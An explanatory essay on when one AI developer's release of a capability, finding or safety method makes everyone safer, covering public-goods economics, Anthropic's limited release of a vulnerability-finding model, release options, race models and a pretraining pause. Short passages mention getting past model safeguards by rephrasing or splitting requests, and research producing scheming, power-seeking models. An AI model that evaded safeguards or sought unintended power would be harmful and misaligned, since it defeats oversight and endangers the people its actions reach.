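# Global public goods supplied by a single AI developer, and when releasing a capability makes everyone safer

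## Public goods, dual-use capabilities and the ways to release them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Selling the model to everyone would have helped maintainers repair that software faster, but it would also have helped criminals break into it faster. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, most of the flaws would have remained until somebody else found them. The company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains.

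Judging a choice like this requires some knowledge of economics, because most of the people who benefit from a repaired flaw never pay for the repair, and of computer security, because several parties have to handle the repair before it protects anyone.

### Public goods and free riding

In economics, a public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, as when many people enjoy the same symphony. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from benefiting, as when a streetlight helps neighbours who didn't pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the source of these examples, treats national defence as the standard case of a good with both properties.

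A club good is non-rival but excludable. A film in a cinema is one, since an extra viewer takes almost nothing away from the others and the cinema can still turn away people without tickets. Technology can move a good from one class to the other. Radio was a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital broadcasters can now shut out listeners who don't pay. An AI model can move in the opposite direction. It is roughly a club good while it stays behind the developer's login, and it stops being one when the developer publishes it for download.

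A global public good benefits people almost everywhere. *Why Cooperate?*, by the economist Scott Barrett, defines it as a good whose benefits, if available to people in any country, are available to people in all countries. Smallpox eradication is about as pure an example as exists, because nobody can catch the disease now, whether or not their government helped to pay. Yet the money was hard to raise. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) puts the global benefits at more than 400 times the cost and still finds that success was not inevitable.

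The usual explanation for this kind of trouble is free riding, or enjoying a good while leaving others to produce it. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to build and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Bob therefore does better by not paying whatever Sally does (100 instead of 25 if she pays, zero instead of −50 if she doesn't). The same is true for Sally, so nobody builds a station that both of them wanted. The problem is worse in large groups. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes David Hume's example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours can manage it because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand can't because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

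If the cost of the station falls to 80, Bob will build it alone because he ends up 20 ahead, and Sally will still listen for free. Her free riding may be unfair, but it no longer prevents the station from being built. A single AI developer can be in Bob's position if the work is cheap enough, or if the developer has enough to gain in revenue, reputation or its own protection. The kind of good also matters, because the largest single contribution sets the level of a best-shot good and the smallest sets the level of a weakest-link good.

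### Dual-use capabilities and collective security

Unlike streetlights, which are of little use to an attacker, the ability to find software flaws serves both attack and defence. It is the standard example of a dual-use capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, explains that an attacker can use AI to discover a flaw quickly, and a defender can use the same ability to find the flaw first and fix it. A developer often can't tell whether a request comes from an attacker or a defender. If it makes its model refuse everything that looks like hacking, it hampers defenders too.

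The overlap isn't complete, though. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow, are different skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was less worried about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an attack and join those into a complete one. This concern was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Defenders also use exploits, for instance to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a company's network by breaking into it. But a maintainer can often fix a flaw without an exploit, while an attacker can do little without one.

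Releasing such a capability improves collective security if it lowers the total expected harm to everyone, which is the probability of each possible harm times its size, added up over all the people it could affect. (In diplomacy, "collective security" means a pact among states to defend one another.) The safety of the developer and its customers is only one part of that total. A company that used its model to repair its own products but told nobody else about the flaws it found in shared code would make its customers safer and leave everyone else as exposed as before.

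*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the difference with a private laboratory that picks the release policy maximising π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm over time (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory counts as its own. Suppose, for illustration, that χ = 0.1. A release that earns the laboratory 20 and causes 100 units of harm is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to it, so it releases. A release that costs it 20 and prevents 100 units of harm is worth −20 + 10 = −10 to it, so it holds back, for much the same reason that Bob wouldn't pay for the radio station at a price of 150.

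Commey's social planner counts all of J, subtracts a separate one-time amount for irreversible losses, and also counts benefits that have little to do with security, such as privacy and competition. These benefits affect whether a release is wise overall, but they can't make it safer.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that somebody can exploit. Many start as ordinary programming mistakes and go unnoticed for years. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake.

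The first step is finding a flaw in the software. While the developers don't know about it, the flaw is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. The finder may then write an exploit. An attacker will use the exploit, while a defender will report the flaw.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a centre that mediates between finders and software makers, describes what happens after someone finds a flaw. The finder reports it to the vendor (the company or volunteers responsible for the software), or to a coordinator if the vendor is hard to reach or several vendors share the problem. The vendor confirms the report and ranks it against others in the queue. It then writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, and tests it, ideally with the finder confirming that it works. The vendor releases the patch and tells the public. Finally,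 whoever runs the software, such as a hospital, a bank or someone with an old laptop, has to install the patch, and finding the flaw early doesn't make them safer until they do.

The parties normally keep a flaw secret between its report and its publication. Anthropic did so for flaws that still lacked a fix, publishing only a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, warns that long secrecy does not necessarily reduce risk. An attacker may find the same flaw independently, and each extra person who knows about it could leak it.

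Releasing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, even if the vendor doesn't describe the flaw. Anyone can compare the software before and after the update, see which lines changed, and work out what mistake the change fixed. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, meaning that the information is public and some machines have the fix while others don't. The time during which a machine lacks an available fix is the patch gap. Keeping quiet about the fix does little to stop attackers, and users are less likely to install an update when they don't know why they need it.

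Experts used to need weeks to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixed, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the attack used. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of that time remains. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and withheld the official descriptions of the flaws. The model produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Fixes for Firefox appear in its public source code before the updated browser ships, so an attacker with the same model could have had that exploit about 18 days before users could get the repaired version. The researchers tested the engine on its own, which is easier to attack than the full browser.

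Windows is harder because its source code is secret. The model still built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, and every one gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in an organisation, and forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker must also choose targets, reach them and avoid detection, but building the exploit, the slow step that defenders had relied on, is now quick.

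Most organisations are far slower than that service. CyberScoop reports that Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that these figures predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding. AI therefore did not create this backlog, but a model that speeds up the discovery of flaws and not the installation of patches will probably add to it.

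### Five ways to release a capability

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged release methods from fully closed to fully open and explained that a more open system is easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for its developer to control. For a dual-use capability, a developer has five practical choices, one of which is to publish what the model found without releasing the model.

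| Option | Who gains the capability | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The developer's own staff | Yes, by releasing later |
| Vetted access | Approved users, usually defenders | Future use only |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone with an account, within the limits that the safeguards set | Future use only |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | No |
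| Publish a finding without the model | Nobody gains the model's ability; everyone learns the finding | No |

Withholding a capability is sometimes the cautious choice, but attackers may still steal the model, build their own or wait for a competitor to publish one. A well-funded state agency has more of these options than a volunteer who maintains a free software library. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how restriction could delay defenders more than attackers. If the developer later decides to release the capability, defenders will not get back the time they lost.

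Vetted access means releasing a model only to users whom the developer has approved. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its scheme into three tiers. Security professionals apply for the tier that fits their work, and Anthropic's filters then block fewer of their requests. The model remains a club good, and the public benefits only through the repairs that approved users make. Anthropic can revoke a user's access, but that user will still know about any flaws they have found. The developer has even less control if approved users get a copy of the model instead of a login, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes for credentialed researchers working with some high-risk models. Solaiman thinks restrictions on who can download a model are unreliable, because people share files with colleagues. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the model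 leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

With general access, anyone can use the model on the developer's servers, and safeguards are meant to refuse or filter dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can still do: watch for suspicious use, limit the number of requests, cut off an account, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Attackers can sometimes get past the safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Defenders lose any legitimate help the safeguards block by mistake.

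Open weights are a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, published so that anyone can run and modify the model. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all of those controls over it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the benefits as broader access, easier customisation and use on one's own machines, and the drawback as the developer's inability to withdraw the model or monitor its use. Safeguards that come with the weights may still deter casual misusers, but Commey assumes, probably rightly, that skilled attackers remove them. Of the options that share the model, only this one makes the capability itself a public good, which is non-excludable, so nobody can keep attackers from using it. A developer can release weights gradually, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes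 over nine months. It can pause at any stage, but it cannot recall weights it has already published.

Publishing a finding without the model gives people a flaw report, a patch or a safety method, but doesn't make them any better at finding the next flaw. The developer can't take back a finding any more than it can take back a published model, but it can tell the maintainer first and everyone else once a fix exists. A published flaw also becomes less dangerous as machines receive the patch, while a published model can keep finding new flaws.

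## Which global public goods one developer can supply alone

A company that publishes a flaw report or a safety method pays for it alone, but people everywhere may benefit. How much they benefit depends on how the company's contribution combines with everyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) distinguished three ways contributions can combine. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applies them to global public goods and places them on a spectrum, from goods that need every country to contribute to goods that need only one.

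### Sum, minimum and maximum

Suppose three actors make efforts of 10, 4 and 1. For an aggregate-effort good, such as slowing climate change, the amount supplied is the sum of their efforts, 15. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne slows climate change equally whichever country does it.

The level of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, here 1. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Barrett's example is polio eradication, which fails if the virus survives in even one country.

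For a best-shot good, the level supplied equals the largest single contribution, which is 10 here. If one country can deflect an asteroid, the whole planet is safe, and two weaker missiles from other countries add nothing. The table shows what happens when one of the three actors doubles its effort.

| Efforts | Aggregate-effort good | Weakest-link good | Best-shot good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
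| 20, 4, 1 (the leader doubles) | 25 | 1 | 20 |
| 10, 8, 1 (the middle actor doubles) | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 10, 4, 2 (the smallest contributor doubles) | 16 | 2 | 10 |

The leader's ten extra units count in full towards the sum and the maximum but don't raise the minimum. To get more of a weakest-link good, the leader has to help the actor that contributes least, which is why Barrett thinks rich countries have a selfish reason to prop up failing states. The 25 in the table is a little optimistic because it assumes that the other two actors contribute as much as before, and they may well respond to the leader's increase by contributing less.

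One country can supply a best-shot good alone. One of Barrett's examples is satellite navigation. The United States built GPS for its own armed forces, found it worth the money, and now anyone with a receiver can use it. But when several countries could supply such a good, each country's leaders would rather see another country pay.

The radio station costs 80 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Bob will build it if he is sure that Sally won't, and Sally reasons the same way about Bob. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is that each holds back with a probability of 80%. Building then brings a sure gain of 20, and waiting brings a 20% chance of getting 100 for free, which is worth the same on average. The station goes unbuilt 64% of the time, although either of them would gain by building it alone. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. With *n* able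 actors, a cost *c* and a benefit *b* to each, the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). With five actors instead of two, it rises from 64% to 76%.

Real actors can usually see that nobody has moved and step in late, so the more likely result is delay. Delay hardly matters for an asteroid due in thirty years, but it matters a lot for a software flaw that attackers are also looking for. The dilemma disappears if everyone knows that only one actor can supply the good. A developer whose model is clearly ahead has nobody to wait for, but the dilemma returns when competitors catch up.

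*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts parts of AI safety into the same three classes. It treats common standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, since developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger people everywhere. Technical breakthroughs are best-shot goods, for example in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. The paper also borrows the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a good whatever others do. It uses the term for great powers, but a large AI company can also fit the definition.

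### A test for a unilateral public good

An asteroid defence protects people who have never heard of it. Most of what an AI developer can give away does nothing until somebody picks it up and uses it, so knowing that a good is best-shot doesn't settle whether one developer can supply it. A good is a unilateral public good, in the strict sense, if it meets three conditions:

- The supplier's own effort is enough to produce a useful quantity, whatever other possible suppliers do.
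- Others benefit without having to act.
- The harm that the good enables is smaller than the benefit.

One developer can supply a global public good alone if, with everyone else behaving exactly as before, its total benefit exceeds the harm done by attackers who exploit it.

| Good | Is the supplier's effort enough? | Do others benefit without acting? | Is the harm smaller than the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
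| Published alignment method | Yes, if the research succeeds | No, other developers must adopt it | Usually, unless it also makes models more capable or rivals bolder |
| Free flaw scanner | Yes | Partly, once maintainers have run it and released fixes | Depends on whether defenders or attackers make better use of it |
| Evidence that a training method is dangerous | Yes | No, other developers must change how they train | Usually, unless it doubles as a recipe |
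| Pause in development | Only until the next developer catches up | Yes, while it lasts | Usually, though a pause also postpones benefits |

None of the four clearly meets every condition. For the goods that others have to use, much depends on who must act and why they would. A maintainer who runs a free scanner protects their own project and reputation, and one maintainer's repair can serve every program that uses the same library. A few thousand willing people can therefore do most of the work of protecting billions, although installing the repairs remains partly a weakest-link task. The condition about harm is the hardest for a scanner to meet, because attackers can scan the same code. A developer can avoid some of this risk by running the scanner itself and sending the results to maintainers privately.

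Rival companies have a weaker motive to adopt an alignment method, meaning a way to make a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. A company that adopts one may give up money, time or performance, while much of the benefit goes to strangers.

Evidence that a method is dangerous has a milder form of the same weakness. One convincing experiment is enough, since other researchers can repeat it, but it helps only if the companies using the method stop. Unlike a method, evidence can also influence developers through third parties. A regulator or large customer who reads it can put pressure on a developer without having to pay to retrain the model.

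### Can one responsible laboratory change the outcome?

In late 2024, people debated online whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One opponent of a single project argued that, if there were several, just one responsible laboratory could change the outcome for all of them. It could find and share an alignment method that keeps working as models grow more capable. It could produce compelling experimental evidence that standard training leads, by default, to models that seek power their developers never meant them to have. Or it could develop safety practices that are also commercially viable, which would leave other companies no excuse for not adopting them. All three work by informing others, unlike a "pivotal act", a drastic step by which one developer would prevent everyone else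 from building dangerous AI.

The critic saw two possible outcomes of the evidence proposal. Either a government stops the other companies, which is centralisation again, or the people in charge elsewhere are persuaded to hold back for perhaps one to three years, until open-source developers or somebody else reaches the same capability. Sharing a full alignment solution would mean giving competitors valuable intellectual property, and the critic had seen little sharing of safety research that bore directly on products. If each of the three things did happen, the critic put the chance of it meaningfully changing catastrophic risk at about 75% for the alignment solution, 30% for the evidence and 20% for the safety practices.

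The opponent of the single project replied that evidence does more than alarm people. Once researchers can produce a scheming model in the lab, they can vary the conditions to learn what causes the scheming, and every project would start checking for it. A company with an aligned model could also use it to examine other companies' models. The critic doubted that more than 500 people could check a technical argument that a model is aligned. The opponent answered that a handful of people check most safety cases, and everyone else defers to them or to a regulator.

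The critic became more hopeful about evidence but was not persuaded about the rest. The percentages are one person's guesses, so they are weak evidence. More usefully, the opponent of the single project, who thought that one good laboratory outweighs one bad one now and for the next few years, conceded that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. In Hirshleifer's terms, safety would then change from something close to a best-shot good into a weakest-link good. How far one developer can protect everyone therefore depends partly on how much damage the most careless developer can do, which grows as models improve.

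### Sharing a safety method

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues for giving alignment methods away, even to adversaries. Suppose the United States develops a better way of detecting when a model is deceiving its users. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals will go on building less safe systems, and the risk that a rival loses control of one will stay the same. Publishing the code, training procedure and tests would make the rivals safer too, and the United States would keep its lead because such methods don't help anyone train a bigger model. The argument is about states, but it applies to companies with little change.

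This approach depends on separating safety from capability, which often isn't possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* acknowledges this and proposes leaving out the capability-relevant details of such methods where possible, and accepting a small downside where it isn't.

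Blomquist and colleagues call the difficulty the "safety-capability paradox" and sort safety work by how badly the paradox affects it. Monitoring tools, testing protocols, procedures for handling incidents and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly well from capability, while technical alignment research, reliability improvements and techniques for supervising very capable models cannot. They also warn about "safety-washing", where a developer describes an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

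Rivals will readily adopt a method that improves their products, as they did with RLHF, but such a method also speeds up the race. If a test or monitoring tool adds nothing to capability, a developer can safely give it away, but a careless company can also ignore it without losing business. Publishing working code would make the tool easier to adopt, though it wouldn't give companies a reason to do so.

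If careless developers don't adopt a safety method, the effect depends on their share of the total risk. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, model overall safety as a weighted sum, γ times the safety investment of the developer that wins the race plus (1 − γ) times that of the loser. If γ is 1, only the winner's investment matters, and a method that the front-runner adopts protects everyone. For plausible values, the risk of disaster rises as γ falls, because losers tend to be less capable competitors that cut more corners to stay in the race, and because each side invests less when it can rely on the other's efforts. For some AI harms, γ is clearly well below 1, since a company can lose the race and still release a model that helps criminals.

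### When a safer technology leads to more risk

Even if everyone adopts the method, total risk may fall by less than expected, because people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Economists call this risk compensation. It usually offsets part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, and it could offset more in a race between developers.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. In each period it also chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, from level 2 upwards, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a version one step weaker does so with the smaller probability δ₁. A state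 that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the enmity between the states. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

Lowering δ₀ makes each deployment of the most powerful version less dangerous but also more tempting. Once one side deploys that version, the other comes under pressure to do the same.

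In one numerical example, *e* is 0.3, δ₁ is 5%, each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level, and one state is at level 2 while the other is at level 1. If δ₀ is above roughly 20%, both states can end up waiting, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If δ₀ is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the two states deploy the most powerful version if they are tied. Below about 17%, both deploy it immediately.

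Suppose a well-meaning researcher publishes a method that cuts δ₀ from 22% to 16%. Before publication, both states wait, and the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3 in about 43% of cases. The cautious deployments that follow a tie end in disaster about 9% of the time, so the overall risk is about 4%. After publication, the leader deploys its best version at once, with a 16% chance of disaster, and the laggard's attempts raise the total to about 17%. The overall risk more than quadruples, even though the method makes the technology more than a quarter safer. Further improvements reduce the risk from there, but even if δ₀ fell to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the overall risk would be about 5%, still slightly higher than at the start.

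This result holds only if the rivals had been holding back from the riskiest version, and the improvement is big enough to tempt them to deploy it but too small to make deploying it safe. If they already deploy the most powerful version at every stage, any improvement lowers the risk because they are no longer holding anything back. Sharing is therefore less worrying between bitter enemies. High enmity raises the overall risk in the model or leaves it unchanged, but it also means that the two sides are probably reckless already.

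The size of the jump is probably due in part to the states having only a few versions to choose from. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which companies choose from a continuous range of performance. In that model, competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but it raises total risk above its old level only under restrictive assumptions, which the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. Companies that already push performance as far as they can are again the ones for which safety improvements always help.

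There is little evidence from real AI development. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise. This is plausible, but it's hard to know what they would have done without RLHF.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states have a reason to prefer it. Modeling Cooperation likewise finds that safety insights reduce risk if they don't scale up to the highest-performing systems. A developer that believes its competitors already release the most capable systems they can build has little reason, under either model, to withhold a safety method. The argument for waiting is stronger when competitors are visibly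 holding something back because they don't trust it.

A leader could also trade its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is self-enforcing under some conditions. It deals with risk compensation directly, but the leader can't do it alone because the laggard has to agree.

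### Restraint as the contrasting case

A developer can also try to make everyone safer by slowing down, which requires no one to adopt anything and gives attackers no tool. But a dangerous capability first exists when the fastest developer reaches it. Delay is therefore a weakest-link good, and a leader acting alone can delay the capability by at most its lead over the next developer. Suppose three developers would reach it in 12, 14 and 20 months. If only the leader pauses for six months, the capability is delayed by two months, because the runner-up then arrives first. If only the runner-up pauses, there is no delay. If both pause for six months, the delay is the full six months. Even with longer pauses, those two could delay it by no more than eight months, because the third developer gets there in month 20.

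Anthropic tried a version of this in late 2026. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

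The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, was less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research, so its staff could keep improving the methods the run will use.

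The same essay committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland rates this more highly and estimates that, if it stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figure is not independent support. Delays from repeated waits add up, unlike the delay from a single pause, but during each wait researchers can still use the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

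The 2 to 3 days measure only one possible benefit of a delay. Anthropic's main stated purpose was to make its own next model safer and harder to steal. It can do that whatever its competitors do, and others benefit without doing anything, so the delay may pass the test in this respect even though it barely changes the date on which dangerous capabilities arrive. How much safer the model will be is unknown because its training has not begun. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley also said that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the company is giving up more than the weeks of delay suggest.

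Restraint by one company buys the world little time, though, and people inside the industry know it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier slowdown at Anthropic was a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

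Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties gives some idea of what an agreement would need. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules. Staying out became expensive, and countries that joined could trust that their sacrifice would not be wasted. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without making cuts themselves. Montreal's goal was also easier to achieve because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it banned, whereas there is no cheap substitute for a more capable AI model.

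### Whose job is it?

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good will blur the responsibility of the companies and states that build the most advanced systems. People often hold these actors responsible for safety, reasonably in the researchers' view, and that gives them a clear duty to act. If all of humanity shares the burden instead, they can excuse their own inaction by pointing to others who aren't contributing. The label might also discourage private investment, because a company that expects to have to give away its safety research may do less of it.

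The worry seems right insofar as a developer's responsibility for its own model differs from its choice to give something to the world. If the model helps someone attack a hospital, the developer has contributed to a harm, much as a factory does when it poisons a river. The factory's owner can't defend the pollution by saying that clean water is a public good which other factories also neglect. The theory of public goods explains why too few companies will write a free scanner or share an alignment method, but it doesn't excuse a company from making its own products safe.

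Blomquist and colleagues recommend matching the remedy to the problem. Governments waste time negotiating a treaty over something a single company could do on its own, as do campaigners who press single companies for something that only works if everyone joins in. A developer can protect its model weights from theft, report the flaws it finds and publish its tests this month without anybody's agreement. But it can delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a year only if it is a year ahead of other developers.

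## When revealing a capability or a finding lowers risk

A free scanner or a published flaw makes the world safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. OpenAI had to guess at this balance in February 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. Other researchers released similar models because they thought defenders needed to study them. Both OpenAI and its critics took their arguments from the disclosure of software flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments hold for AI and sets out the conditions under which publication reduces misuse.

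### The conditions

Taken apart, the security argument for publishing dangerous knowledge has five premises:

1. Attackers already have the knowledge or would soon get it anyway.
2. Defenders can make better use of it than attackers can.
3. Publication leads more people to work on a fix.
4. An effective fix exists.
5. The fix can reach the people who need it at a bearable cost.

Publication can still lower risk if one of these conditions is only weakly met. For example, if a fix is complete and installs automatically, it hardly matters that attackers have learned something new. But if no fix is possible, publication barely helps defenders and at best does no harm.

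Attackers can discover unpublished knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. In the debate over text generators, some people doubted that publication would make much difference to states, which might employ their own researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe think this may be true of some states, but they warn against judging by the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power. Defenders might also have made the discovery without help, in which case they gain little from its publication. A warning is worth most when somebody has found one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, and little when a technology has a single obvious misuse that everybody already knows.

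To use published knowledge, an attacker has to notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight is most useful to strong groups that came close to discovering it, working code to weaker groups, and a trained model to groups that can't afford to train their own. A researcher can therefore shift the balance towards defence by publishing only some parts of the work, although defensive material can help attackers too. For example, a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a system for detecting fake text.

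Fixes vary even more. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines download it automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a computer-security researcher showed that anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key to all its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better defences against nuclear weapons.

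Two earlier works that Shevlane and Dafoe summarise reached compatible results. One, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) by the legal scholar Peter Swire, asks why openness suits open-source software but not armies. Software flaws are hard to keep secret because an attacker can test a copy of a program thousands of times at home, and knowing about the flaws prompts programmers to improve the code. A minefield is dangerous to test, so an army that published a map of its land mines would help the enemy, and it would learn little in return.

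Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, in *Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2010), studied governments that hold information useful to terrorists, such as the weak points of nuclear power plants. They found that the effect of publishing it depends on how likely the terrorists are to have it already, and on how well the government uses openness to find and fix further weaknesses. Publishing the same information can therefore make one country safer and another less safe, depending on how promptly each repairs its power plants.

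### Why the lesson of software may not carry over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI research meets these conditions as often as software flaws do. AI automates tasks that normally take human intelligence, so its misuse tends to exploit the ways people deal with one another, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's useful and long-standing habit of recognising each other by voice. Some researchers proposed warning society about machine-written text, but constant suspicion is tiring and may lead people to distrust true information.

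The usual defense against AI-generated fakes is detection, and publishing a model can help people build a detector for its output. But attackers can use the detector too. The paper introducing Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered the model's output through a detector and found that the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a reliable detector may be impractical. Catching a cloned voice might require software that listens to everybody's calls and sometimes flags real people. The defenders best placed to build such systems are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, which are also the most likely to have made the discovery without the publication.

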